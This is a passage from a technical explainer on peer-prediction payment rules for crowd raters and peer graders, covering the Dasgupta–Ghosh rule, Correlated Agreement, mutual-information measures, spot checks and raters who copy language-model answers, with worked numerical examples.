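Different choices of *f* give different measures. With *f*(*t*) = |*t* − 1|, the measure is the sum of the absolute values in the Delta matrix. In the photo example, this is 4 × 0.0324 = 0.1296, twice the honest pay under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. With *f*(*t*) = −log *t*, it is the mutual information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, about 0.0195 bits here. Another choice gives the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix, each divided by the product of the separate probabilities. This sum is 0.0284 in the example, and its square root is 0.168, the value of kappa.

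These measures are useful for payment because a rater can't increase them by misreporting. Raters choose a report based on their own signal, without seeing the other rater's report, so misreporting can lose information about that report but can't add any. If A says "clean" half the time when they see "offensive", the first measure falls by 50% and Shannon's by 58%. Plain agreement lacks this property, since constant reports increase it.

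The square root rule fits the same pattern in a more limited way. On average, it pays the sum of the square roots of each label's match rate. With two labels and interchangeable raters, this sum ranges from 1 for independent reports to about 1.41 for identical, evenly split ones. Kamble and colleagues prove that the sum can't rise when all raters distort their signals in the same way, so their guarantee covers only shared strategies.

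If a requester could pay raters the mutual information between their reports, honesty would be a dominant strategy. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule doesn't achieve this because it keeps the signs of the Delta matrix. An honest A therefore loses money when B swaps the labels, although A's reports are as informative about B's as before. A measure based on absolute values would still pay A, but to use it, the requester must know which reports go together, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume an unlimited number of photos from which to learn this. Kong notes that no finite number of photos gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon mutual information either, and avoids the problem by using determinant mutual information.

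## More than two labels

Many rating tasks offer more than two labels. Students may grade essays from one to five, and people labeling animal photos may choose from a list of species. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved their result only for two labels, but a requester can apply the same rule to any number of labels.

Constant reports and other uninformed strategies still earn nothing on average, because the rows and columns of the Delta matrix sum to zero however many labels there are. But with more than two labels, raters who look at the photos can earn more by hiding part of what they see.

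### Apes, monkeys and leopards

Suppose two raters sort photos of apes, monkeys and leopards. They often disagree about whether an animal is an ape or a monkey, but rarely mistake either for a leopard. The table shows how often each pair of signals occurs on the same photo.

| | B sees "ape" | B sees "monkey" | B sees "leopard" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees "ape"** | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
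| **A sees "monkey"** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| **A sees "leopard"** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Subtracting the product of the separate probabilities from each cell gives the Delta matrix.

| | "ape" | "monkey" | "leopard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"ape"** | 0.0771 | 0.0271 | −0.1042 |
| **"monkey"** | 0.0271 | 0.0771 | −0.1042 |
| **"leopard"** | −0.1042 | −0.1042 | 0.2084 |

Honest raters match on 72% of shared photos. Their expected agreement is 0.27² + 0.27² + 0.46² = 0.3574, so they earn 0.72 − 0.3574 = 0.3626 per photo.

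Suppose both raters call every monkey an ape. Their disagreements about apes and monkeys become matches, and the match rate rises to 92%. They say "ape" more often, so the baseline rises too, but only to 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.5032. They earn the difference, 0.4168, which is 15% more than honest raters earn, and the requester can no longer tell apes from monkeys.

Honesty is still an equilibrium in this example. A rater who merges the two labels while the reference rater is honest earns only 0.3126. But once more than about 32% of the other raters call monkeys apes, a rater earns more by doing the same.

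### When merging labels can't pay

Merging pays here because the Delta entry for "ape" and "monkey" is positive. A rater who sees an ape should think it more likely than usual that the other rater sees a monkey (37% instead of 27%). Shnayder and colleagues call a set of labels *categorical* if this never happens, so that seeing one label makes every other label less likely for the peer:

Pr(B sees *j*, given that A sees *i*) < Pr(B sees *j*), for every *j* other than *i*.

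Multiplying both sides by the probability that A sees *i* shows that every off-diagonal entry of the Delta matrix is negative. Each row sums to zero, so the diagonal entries must be positive.

If the labels are categorical, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is strongly truthful. As with two labels, honest raters' expected pay includes every positive entry in the matrix and no negative ones, so no other strategy can pay more. Raters who would give different reports after seeing the same label miss a positive entry on the diagonal, and raters who share a strategy that merges two labels add negative entries. Only a shared relabelling avoids both losses and so pays as much as honesty.

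The condition is also necessary if the Delta matrix is symmetric, as it is when the raters are interchangeable. If the labels aren't categorical, the entry for some pair of different labels is zero or positive, and by symmetry the entry for the reversed pair is the same. Raters who merge those two labels add both entries to their pay and earn at least as much as honest raters.

With two labels, the condition only requires the raters' signals to be positively related. It also holds with more labels if raters are equally likely to make every kind of mistake. If raters see the true label with probability *q* and each wrong label with a smaller probability *e*, the Delta entry for two different labels is −(*q* − *e*)² times the product of their base rates, so it is always negative. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks might fit this description.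 They don't expect it to fit the ImageNet challenge, where many of the 1,000 labels are similar.

Ordered scales are also unlikely to fit. A grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 out of 5 has reason to expect more 1s and 2s from other graders. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, graders could therefore earn more by agreeing to give a 1 whenever they thought an essay deserved a 1 or a 2.

### The test on peer grades

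Shnayder and colleagues checked the condition on data from a large provider of online courses. They used 104 questions from 17 courses, each with more than 100 submissions, and 325,523 peer assessments in total. No question had more than five options. One question asked how well a student had presented their ideas, with three options from "Not much of a style at all" to "Strong, flowing writing style".

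The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of those with four or five. On the longer scales, neighbouring grades tended to be positively related, as expected if graders roughly agreed about quality but set the boundaries between grades differently. The researchers had only the students' reports, so they had to assume these were close to what the students really thought.

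In the animal example, a requester could avoid the problem by dividing the reward for each match by the label's frequency, as Radanovic and colleagues do. Honest raters in a large batch would earn 1.02 per photo, while raters who all called monkeys apes would earn 0.84, because a match on a more common label earns less. But this rule relies on the self-predicting condition. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) cites evidence from online courses that peer grades probably violate this condition too, especially when the scale has many grades.

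### Correlated Agreement

Shnayder and colleagues' own solution, *Correlated Agreement*, changes what counts as a match:

1. For each pair of labels, find out whether the Delta entry is positive.
2. Score a pair of reports 1 if the entry for those labels is positive, and 0 otherwise.
3. Pay the score for the two raters' reports on the shared task, minus the score for their reports on two different tasks.

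In the animal example, "ape" now matches "monkey" as well as "ape". Honest raters therefore match on 92% of shared photos and 50.32% of different ones, and earn the difference, 0.4168. Previously, they could earn this amount only by merging the labels.

On a five-point scale where only neighbouring grades are positively related, the scores would be as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
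| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A 2 matches a 1 or a 3, but a 1 doesn't match a 3, so the rule doesn't divide the grades into separate groups. A grader who always gives a 3 matches more often than one who always gives a 1, but each matches just as often when the two reports are about different essays, so both earn zero on average.

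The proof that honesty can't be beaten takes only a few lines. Let *T*(*r*, *s*) be the score when A reports *r* and B reports *s*. If A reports *f*(*i*) after seeing *i*, and B reports *g*(*j*) after seeing *j*, the average pay is the sum over all pairs of signals of

Δ(*i*, *j*) × *T*(*f*(*i*), *g*(*j*)).

When both raters are honest, the score is 1 exactly where Δ is positive, so they earn the sum of all the positive entries. Any other deterministic strategies also multiply each entry by 0 or 1, and no choice of 0s and 1s gives a larger sum. As under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, randomizing can't increase this, and uninformed strategies earn zero because the rows and columns of Δ sum to zero.

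Correlated Agreement is therefore *informed truthful*. Raters cannot earn more than they would if both were honest, and they earn strictly less if either uses an uninformed strategy. This is weaker than strong truthfulness, because raters who look at the task but misreport what they see may earn as much as honest ones.

The requester needs to know only the signs of the Delta matrix's entries, not their sizes. Raters can therefore differ in accuracy, provided the signs are the same for every pair. Raters don't need to know the probabilities either, as long as they trust the requester to have the right signs.

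Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules on three million peer assessments from the course provider edX. Pay varied less under Correlated Agreement than under the other rules. But the extra pay for effort was fairly small under all of them, because peers often disagreed. Burrell and Schoenebeck, who used both simulated and real peer grades, found that a rule's theoretical guarantee only roughly predicted how well it resisted strategic grading.

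### What clustered labels cost

Correlated Agreement removes the reward for calling monkeys apes but doesn't penalize doing so. "Ape" and "monkey" both count as matching "ape" and "monkey" but not "leopard", so they earn the same score whatever the other rater says. Shnayder and colleagues call such labels *clustered*. A rater who sees a primate could choose between the two names by coin toss and still earn 0.4168.

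The next table shows A's average pay under three rules in the animal example. The figures for the rule that divides by frequency assume a large batch.

| A's strategy | Everyone else's strategy | Dasgupta–Ghosh | Correlated Agreement | Division by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.363 | 0.417 | 1.024 |
| Calls monkeys apes | Honest | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.839 |
| Calls monkeys apes | Call monkeys apes | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.839 |
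| Swaps "ape" and "monkey" | Honest | 0.263 | 0.417 | 0.654 |

Shnayder and colleagues think raters who have already made the effort to look can reasonably be expected to report honestly if no other strategy pays more. In their model, a rater either looks or doesn't. In practice, a glance may be enough to rule out a leopard, while telling an ape from a monkey may take a closer look. Correlated Agreement pays nothing for that closer look, so a requester who needs the distinction shouldn't rely on it.

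About half of the 104 peer-grading questions had clustered labels. For the rest, Correlated Agreement is strongly truthful unless the two raters can each apply a different relabelling without changing which reports match. The five-point scale above has no clustered labels because every row of scores is different.

### Learning the signs from the reports

A requester who doesn't know the signs can estimate them. Shnayder and colleagues propose having two raters label the same large set of tasks, which the requester then randomly splits into two halves. In each half, the requester checks whether each pair of labels occurs more or less often than the labels' separate frequencies would predict. The requester then scores each half using the signs estimated from the other.

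Without the split, blind raters would profit from coincidences. In any finite set of photos, some pairs of labels occur together slightly more often than their frequencies predict, and the rule would count exactly those pairs as matches. Two raters who tossed fair coins to label 100 photos "clean" or "offensive" would earn about 0.04 per photo, more than half of the 0.065 that honest raters earn under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule when 90% of photos are clean. If the signs come from other photos, coincidences in the scored photos don't affect which pairs count as matches, and the coin tossers earn zero on average.

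Raters can still influence the signs that the requester applies to the other half, but this can't earn them more than honest reports scored with the true signs. Such reports already earn the sum of the positive entries in the Delta matrix, which is the most that any combination of scores and strategies can earn. The requester may also get some signs wrong by chance, so the guarantee is approximate, though mistakes are most likely for entries close to zero, where they matter least. With enough tasks, it is very likely that no strategy earns more than a small amount above honest reporting, but the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of labels.

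Peer grading provides little data for this. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, a course typically has about ten assignments, and each student grades three to six submissions per assignment. Each student therefore grades only 30 to 60 submissions, but a five-point scale has 25 pairs of grades. The requester would have to combine reports from many students and assume that the same signs apply to all of them, even though students differ in skill and strictness.

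Estimating the signs separately for each pair of raters can also reward a rater who swaps the labels. In a two-label example from Witt and colleagues, one rater is honest and the other swaps the labels. Under the estimated signs, opposite labels count as matches, so the swapper earns full pay. With signs fixed in advance, the swapper would lose money. Pooling the reports of all raters should also keep the swapper from earning full pay if most raters are honest.

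Witt and colleagues designed a scheme for computers that jointly train a model. It uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule with only two labels, "raise" and "lower", to avoid estimating signs. These labels are categorical if every computer does better than chance. This condition held in all ten rounds of their tests on fine-tuning language models, in each of four subject areas.

A requester could do the same with the animal photos by asking only whether each one shows a primate or a leopard. Honest raters would earn 0.4168, and the rule would be strongly truthful. The answers would not show which primates were apes, but the requester would know that from the start.

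### What no rule of this kind can do

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no choice of scores can separate apes from monkeys if the requester knows only the signs of the Delta matrix. Swapping the matrix's "ape" and "monkey" rows leaves all its signs the same, so the requester would have to use the same scores for the original matrix and the swapped one. Honest reports under one matrix have the same probabilities as reports under the other when A swaps the two labels. The scores therefore can't make honesty pay more than swapping under both matrices.

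Even knowing the exact probabilities isn't always enough. Suppose the requester can choose any score for each pair of reports, and subtracts the score on different photos as before. Let *H* be the sum of the scores for ape–ape and monkey–monkey, and let *K* be the sum for ape–monkey and monkey–ape. In the animal example,

- honesty pays 0.05 × (*H* − *K*) more than when A swaps "ape" and "monkey" and B is honest;
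- honesty pays 0.0271 × (*K* − *H*) more than the average of two other cases, one where both raters call all primates apes and one where both call them all monkeys.

No scores can achieve strong truthfulness, because it would require *H* to be larger than *K* in the first line and smaller in the second. If *H* and *K* are equal, as in Correlated Agreement, A earns the same by swapping as by reporting honestly. If they differ, some kind of misreporting pays more than honesty. Rules that use fixed scores therefore cannot avoid the weakness with clustered labels.

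Rules without fixed scores can avoid this result. Dividing by frequency does so in the table above, because the payment for each match depends on how often raters use the label. Paying by mutual information is another option. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as covering any finite set of labels, however they are related. In the animal example, merging apes and monkeys reduces the Shannon information between the reports from 0.608 to 0.594 bits, so honest reports would earn only about 2% more than merged ones.

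Determinant mutual information, which uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, penalises merging labels much more heavily. Aznag and colleagues explain that it is zero whenever the table lacks full rank, as it does when a label goes unused. Raters who called every monkey an ape would earn nothing, even though their reports still identified the leopards.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, ask when honesty can be a *strict equilibrium*, in which a rater always loses by misreporting if the others are honest. This is a more modest goal because it allows other equilibria to pay more.

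They prove that no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium unless the requester can recognise each rater's labels from the joint probabilities. Suppose the requester has the table for the animal example without the names of A's labels. One row reads 0.15, 0.10, 0.02 and another reads 0.10, 0.15, 0.02. A requester who knows only the signs can't tell which of these rows is "ape", because both fit, so no rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium here with only that knowledge. Correlated Agreement does provide a strict equilibrium when no two rows or columns of signs are the same.

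A requester who knows that "ape" is paired with "ape" more often than with "monkey" can tell the rows apart. In this example, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule then makes honest reporting a strict equilibrium, but raters still earn more if they all merge the labels.

For rules that pay for each report separately, Zheng and colleagues give an exact condition. After seeing an animal, a rater holds a belief that assigns a probability to each label the reference rater might report. With three labels, each belief is a point in a triangle. The average pay for any report is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the beliefs for which a given report pays best form a region with straight edges. For any frequencies of the reference rater's labels, all beliefs that could follow "ape" must lie in one region, and all those that could follow "monkey" in another. The requester must also be able to set the edges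 using only the reference rater's reports on other tasks. If the requester knows only the signs and no two rows or columns are the same, this method produces the payments of Correlated Agreement.

A requester might instead ask raters how likely each answer is to be true. Zheng and colleagues consider two raters whose mistakes are independent and whose accuracy the requester doesn't know exactly. If the payment rule pays for each report separately, it can't elicit an average of a rater's beliefs unless that average reveals all the probabilities. On a three-point scale, for example, the requester can't ask only for the expected grade, because a grader who is sure that an essay deserves a 2 would give the same answer as one who thinks a 1 and a 3 are equally likely. The requester would have to ask for the probability of every grade.

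Even this works only if the other raters' signals carry enough information about the truth. If only one rater recognises a banned symbol, for example, comparing reports can't reward that rater for recognising it.

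## Uninformative agreement that the baseline misses

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule subtracts only the agreement that two raters' overall label frequencies would produce, so it still rewards agreement based on a feature that takes little effort to check and varies from task to task. Suppose half of all photos are in landscape format, and two raters label those "clean" and the rest "offensive". Their labels match on every photo they share but on only half of the pairs of different photos, so they earn 0.5 per photo without knowing what any photo shows.

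If a share *s* of the photos has the feature, raters who report only whether each photo has it earn 2*s*(1 − *s*). When 90% of photos are clean, honest raters who are 80% accurate earn 0.0648, and raters who report a feature found on 3.4% of photos earn as much. Honest raters who never made a mistake would earn only 0.18.

Shuffling the photos doesn't help, because each photo keeps its format wherever it appears in the list. Shnayder and colleagues assume in their proof about shuffling that the tasks differ only in the rater's signal.

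A rater who reports the format while the reference rater is honest earns nothing, since format is unrelated to content. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium, though not the highest-paying one. If raters can instead report a feature that does predict content, honesty may no longer be an equilibrium.

### Two albums

Suppose the photos come from two equally large albums, one 90% clean and the other 90% offensive. Raters who look at the photos are right 80% of the time, as before. Others call everything in the first album "clean" and everything in the second "offensive" without opening a photo.

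| Strategy of both raters | Match rate | Overall baseline | Score | Within-album baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.6152 | 0.0648 |
| Label by album | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

With the overall baseline, a rater who labels by album earns 0.24 even when the reference rater is honest, compared with 0.18 for looking at the photos. The album predicts a photo's true label 90% of the time, which is more accurate than the rater's own judgment. But the requester already knows which album each photo came from and is paying to find the photos that don't fit their album's usual label.

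The requester can solve this by taking the penalty photos from the same album as the shared photo. Raters who label by album then give the same answer for every photo in an album, so they earn nothing. Honest raters also earn less, because 0.1152 of their original 0.18 came from the difference between the albums. The requester has to make the payment scale about 2.8 times as large to cover the same effort.

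This works only for features that the requester knows about. If raters agree to go by format within each album, they earn 0.5 again.

### Tasks of different kinds

A within-group baseline also requires each rater to have several tasks of the same kind. Mandal and colleagues, in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, consider a maps platform where raters may not have them. The platform asks visitors whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it is wheelchair accessible and whether it serves wine, and the usual answer differs from question to question.

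Correlated Agreement, which counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance, can fail here even if the requester knows the right signs for each question. In an example with three questions, honest raters lose about 0.08 on average, while a rater who always gives the same answer earns about 0.15 when paired with an honest partner. The penalty answers come from questions with different usual answers, so they no longer indicate how much agreement to expect on the bonus question.

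Mandal and colleagues therefore change how the requester decides what counts as a match:

1. Randomly choose a bonus question, and a different penalty question for each rater.
2. For each pair of answers, find the probability that two raters give that pair on the bonus question.
3. Subtract the average probability of the same pair over all possible choices of two penalty questions.
4. Count the pair as a match if the result is positive.
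5. Pay the score on the bonus question minus the score on the penalty questions.

Blind raters can sometimes earn a little under this rule, but honest raters always earn more if each question's table of differences is symmetric and contains no zeros. If answers to two questions about the same place are related, as with alcohol and wine, a variant of the rule uses the answers' joint probabilities in step 3.

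The researchers simulated the rule using answer frequencies for 20,885 combinations of region, type of business and question. In one test, 80% of users were honest and the rest all said "yes", all said "no" or all answered by tossing a coin. Honest users earned more than the others in every region and type of business. Under the rules of Radanovic and colleagues and of Kamble and colleagues, users could earn more with at least one of these blind strategies than by being honest.

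None of these simulated users chose their answers by the question alone, for example by always saying "yes" about wheelchair access and "no" about wine. The proof also assumes that each rater uses one strategy for every task, which Mandal and colleagues acknowledge may be restrictive when tasks differ. In the album example, if penalty photos come from both albums, their rule pays honest raters 0.33 and raters who label by album 0.75. A single rater who labels by album earns 0.49 with an honest partner. So the rule is fair to honest raters when tasks differ, but it doesn't stop raters from using the kind of task as their answer.

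### Reports that depend on other tasks

Raters may also let what they see in one task affect their report on another, as when a grader compares each essay with the others in the pile. Zhang and Schoenebeck found by computer search that with three labels, a rater can sometimes gain from doing this under Correlated Agreement, even if the reference rater is honest. In their counterexample, the rater has also seen the task that supplies the penalty.

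They solve this with the form of penalty already described, which compares A's report on the shared task with B's report on a task that A hasn't seen. A's other signals then don't affect the pay for that report, so honesty is an equilibrium again.

They propose a rule called *matching agreement* to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as well. The requester takes A's report on the shared task and two of B's reports, one on the same task and one on another. The requester then uses the joint probabilities to work out which of B's reports is more likely to be on the same task as A's. A gains 1 if that report is the one on the shared task, loses 1 if it is the one on the other task, and gets nothing if the two are equally likely. With two positively related labels, these payments are the same as in the version of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule that compares one of A's reports with two of B's.

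The guarantee doesn't extend to albums, because Zhang and Schoenebeck assume that raters can tell tasks apart only by their signals. They say this assumption rules out signals that take little effort to observe. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) studies strategies that span all of a rater's tasks under Kong's determinant rule, and it also assumes that the tasks are similar.

### The case for spot checks alone

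Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that no payment rule based only on reports can rule out coordination on features that are easy to observe. For example, a student grading an essay can see its length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance, and a reviewer can judge a restaurant's decor without eating there.

The proof considers rules that work without prior knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Suppose such a rule can elicit either of two signals in equilibrium. One signal must pay at least as much as the other, and in some settings it will be the one that takes less effort to observe. Raters then prefer that signal even if both pay the same. Every such rule therefore has settings in which honest raters would all be better off reporting something the requester doesn't care about. The theorem doesn't establish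 how common those settings are.

A requester who can obtain some trusted labels can check a share of the photos and pay for the rest either by peer prediction or at a flat fee. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the flat fee requires no more checks than peer prediction and usually gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty becomes a rater's best choice whatever other raters do. Their result covers the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule and its main successors.

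In the photo example, suppose 90% of photos are clean, looking costs the equivalent of 1 cent, and the scale is $1. For each checked photo, the requester pays for matching the true label and subtracts a baseline calculated from other checked photos. On average, an honest rater earns 10.8 cents per checked photo, and a rater who reports the photo's format earns nothing. If the requester pays a flat fee for unchecked photos, looking is worthwhile once 9.3% of photos are checked.

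If the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule sets the pay for unchecked photos, raters who all report the format earn 50 cents for each one, while honest raters earn about 6.5 cents. The requester would have to check about 82% of photos for honest raters to earn more overall.

Trusted raters are less useful here for the same reason. When the other raters guess independently, a 1% chance of meeting a trusted rater can be enough to make looking worthwhile. But if the others all report the format, a rater who switches to honesty loses 0.5 with each of them. Even if looking takes no effort, more than 88% of reference raters would have to be trusted for the switch to be worthwhile.

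Gao and colleagues assume for simplicity that the cheap signal takes no effort to obtain, that all raters see the same one, and that it is unrelated to quality, though they say the results extend to less extreme cases. They treat the reward for a checked report as fixed and ignore the total amount paid, which makes more sense for course marks than for wages. An honest rater must also do better on a checked task than one who reports the cheap signal. This condition fails in the album example if the requester checks only accuracy, because labelling by album is right more often than looking, so the checks need a within-album baseline too.

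### Replies to the objection

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object to treating the reward for checked tasks as fixed. In the photo example, multiplying that reward by ten would reduce the necessary share of checks from 9.3% to 0.93%, so the number of checks alone is a poor basis for comparing the two schemes. They also point out that the theorem applies only if raters would prefer the low-effort signal even when looking took no effort, which already assumes that peer prediction fails.

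Their third reply is that the requester doesn't have to pay for each task separately. When payments can't be negative, the requester can motivate the same effort for less money by ranking raters by total score and paying them by rank.

Xu and colleagues measured a payment rule by the share of tasks a requester would have to check to get the same effort for the same total pay. They simulated 50 raters who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, with accuracy figures from a real crowdsourcing dataset. At moderate effort, Correlated Agreement was equivalent to checking slightly less than half of the tasks, and plain agreement pay was equivalent to checking more than 60%.

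Plain agreement did so well because the simulation left out coordination between raters, which usually defeats it. The raters always reported what they saw, and those who made less effort answered at random more often, independently of each other. The figures therefore show how well each score tracks effort, but not how well it would withstand coordination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that signals that take little effort to judge could still make the objection "a very strong critique". Their example is a person comparing two chatbot answers, who can judge which sounds more authoritative much more easily than which is true.

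Another reply uses the fact that careful raters often know what careless ones will think. Someone who has read an essay can tell how good its grammar is and whether its argument is sound, while someone who has only skimmed it can judge just the grammar. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) therefore lets graders report both their considered grade and the grade they would give after a quick look. Careful graders can predict the quick grades, but quick graders can't predict the considered ones, so the requester can reward the two kinds of information differently. The method depends on that one-way relationship, which may not hold if the low-effort signal is a language model's answer that careful raters haven't seen.

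### Known answers for only some raters

A requester can test a few raters and use them to assess the others, instead of checking the same share of everyone's work. In *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019), the requester gives tasks with known answers only to the first few raters and estimates their accuracy. The requester then uses their answers on new tasks to assess the next group, which helps to assess a third.

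Suppose the requester knows that 90% of photos are clean and that B is 80% accurate. When B says "clean", the photo is clean 97.3% of the time, and when B says "offensive", it is still clean 69.2% of the time. On their shared photos, A says "clean" to 78.4% of those that B called clean and 61.5% of those that B called offensive. Let *x* be the chance that A calls a clean photo "clean", and *y* the chance that A calls an offensive photo "clean". Then

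- 0.973*x* + 0.027*y* = 0.784;
- 0.692*x* + 0.308*y* = 0.615.

The solution is *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.2, so A is also 80% accurate. With two labels, A's score is *x* − *y*, or 0.6. A rater who always says "clean" scores 0, and one who swaps the labels scores −0.6. Unlike pay under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the score doesn't depend on how accurate B is, as long as B's answers carry some information and the raters share enough photos. In a simulation by Goel and Faltings, 30 known-answer tasks given to five raters were enough to assess 780 raters in four rounds.

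These equations assume that A's and B's answers are related only through the true label. Suppose half the photos are clean, B looks at half of all the photos and reports the format of the rest, and A reports only the format. Known-answer tasks would correctly give B a score of 0.3. But A would score 1.67, above an honest rater's 0.6, because the equations count all of A's agreement with B as accuracy. They would also imply that A calls 133% of clean photos "clean", which should at least alert the requester. If A had been in the first group, A would have scored zero on the known-answer tasks.

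### Raters who copy a language model

Raters can now use a language model to complete almost any task with little effort. If two raters paste each item into the same model and submit its answers, they agree far more often than their label frequencies would predict. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had used language models for a summarising task. The paper focuses on work such as judging whether a comment is offensive, where a requester may want people's own opinions even if a model's answers are good.

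They adapt Correlated Agreement by having the requester also ask a model to label the tasks, and requiring the shared task and the penalty task to have the same model label. This works like the within-album baseline, except that tasks are grouped by model label instead of by album. A rater who submits exactly the labels the requester obtained gives the same report on every task in a group, and so earns nothing.

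In practice, the copied answers may differ from the requester's, because models can answer the same question differently each time and raters may use other models. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two results:

- If the requester's labels account for nearly all of the connection between copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth, no cheating strategy can earn much more than honesty.
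- If they account for less, honest raters still earn more than those who copy or guess on some or all tasks, provided that two careful raters' answers are more closely related than two copied answers or one of each. This comparison is among tasks with the same model label.

The second result doesn't cover raters who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's output, for instance by answering "offensive" if either one is "offensive".

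The researchers tested these conditions with five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The first condition generally failed, because even two sets of answers from the same model remained related after the researchers accounted for a third set. The second condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters. When the requester used a different model, the copied answers often remained much more closely related to people's answers than random answers would be.

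They then tested how well the scores identified cheaters in two datasets. In the first, five workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary labellers and two experts rated each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the labellers with simulated copiers of GPT-4, up to 20% with random guessers, and up to 20% with raters who nearly always gave the most common label.

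The table shows the average chance that a real labeller scored higher than a simulated cheater, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A tenth of trials fell below the figure in brackets.

| Judgement | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
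| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The adaptation made little difference for the comments but a large one for the chatbot answers. Labelling half of the tasks with a model was usually enough to improve on ordinary Correlated Agreement. But the cheaters were simulated, and the requester used the same model as they did. Real raters can choose from many newer models, and the requester won't know which ones they use.

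Honest raters also earn less when the model is more accurate. Suppose half of all photos are clean, and a model labels 95% of them correctly. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', honest raters who are 80% accurate earn 0.18 under the ordinary baseline but only 0.034 when the requester compares only photos that share a model label. To cover the same effort, the requester has to scale payments up by a factor of more than five.

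### Continuous impressions and two labels

A rater who opens a photo or reads an essay learns much more than two labels can express. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) note in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that this extra detail lets raters coordinate on something irrelevant, such as an essay's first word. Even raters who respond only to quality have a reason to shift the cut-off between the labels. In the earlier bell-curve example, they ended up calling half of all photos offensive.

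A cut-off can be an equilibrium only if a rater whose impression is exactly at it expects to earn the same from either answer. Under plain agreement pay, this rater must expect the reference rater to say "offensive" half the time. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, this rater must expect the reference rater to say "offensive" as often as raters do overall. In the bell-curve example, each condition holds only when the cut-off is at the middle of the curve.

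Suppose the requester sets the cut-off slightly higher, so that honest raters call 47.2% of photos offensive. A rater at the cut-off then expects the reference rater to say "offensive" 48.4% of the time. That is less than half, so plain agreement pay favours "clean" and pushes the cut-off further from the middle. But it is more than the overall rate of 47.2%, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule favours "offensive" and moves the cut-off back towards the middle.

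This is a problem for the within-album baseline. If impressions in each album follow their own bell curve, the same reasoning applies to each album separately. Raters would gradually move towards calling half the photos in each album offensive, even though one album is mostly clean and the other mostly offensive. They could then call the same photo "offensive" in the first album and "clean" in the second.

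## How many tasks the correction needs

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays honest raters more on average than raters who always say "clean", but on a small set of photos, chance can reverse that order. When 90% of photos are clean and the baseline uses one penalty report from each rater, an honest rater's score averages 0.0648 per photo with a standard deviation of 0.67. Two raters who always say "clean" score exactly 0 on every photo.

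With the scale at 15.4 cents, which just covers 1 cent's worth of effort, an honest rater's pay averages 1 cent per photo with a standard deviation of 10.4 cents. If the scores on different photos were independent, an honest rater would have about a 15% chance of a negative total after 100 photos. The average total grows in proportion to the number of photos, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 433 photos, the average total is two standard deviations above zero, and about one honest rater in 44 would still have a negative total. A moderator who labels 1,500 photos in an eight-hour shift would reach 433 in a little over two hours.

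### Rare labels and better baselines

The number of photos needed depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows how many photos it takes for the average honest total to be two standard deviations above zero if raters are right 80% of the time.

| Share of photos that are clean | Average honest score per photo | Photos needed, one penalty report from each rater | Photos needed, baseline averaged over all pairs |
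|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.173 | 63 | 30 |
| 90% | 0.065 | 433 | 166 |
| 95% | 0.034 | 1,526 | 494 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 34,500 | 8,800 |

Rare labels are the hard case because they shrink the average score much more than they shrink the noise. When 99% of photos are clean, both raters see "offensive" on 4.6 photos in 100, and in about 4.0 of those, both have misread a clean photo. If their signals were unrelated, they would both see "offensive" on 4.2 in 100. Distinguishing 4.6 from 4.2 takes about 23 full shifts.

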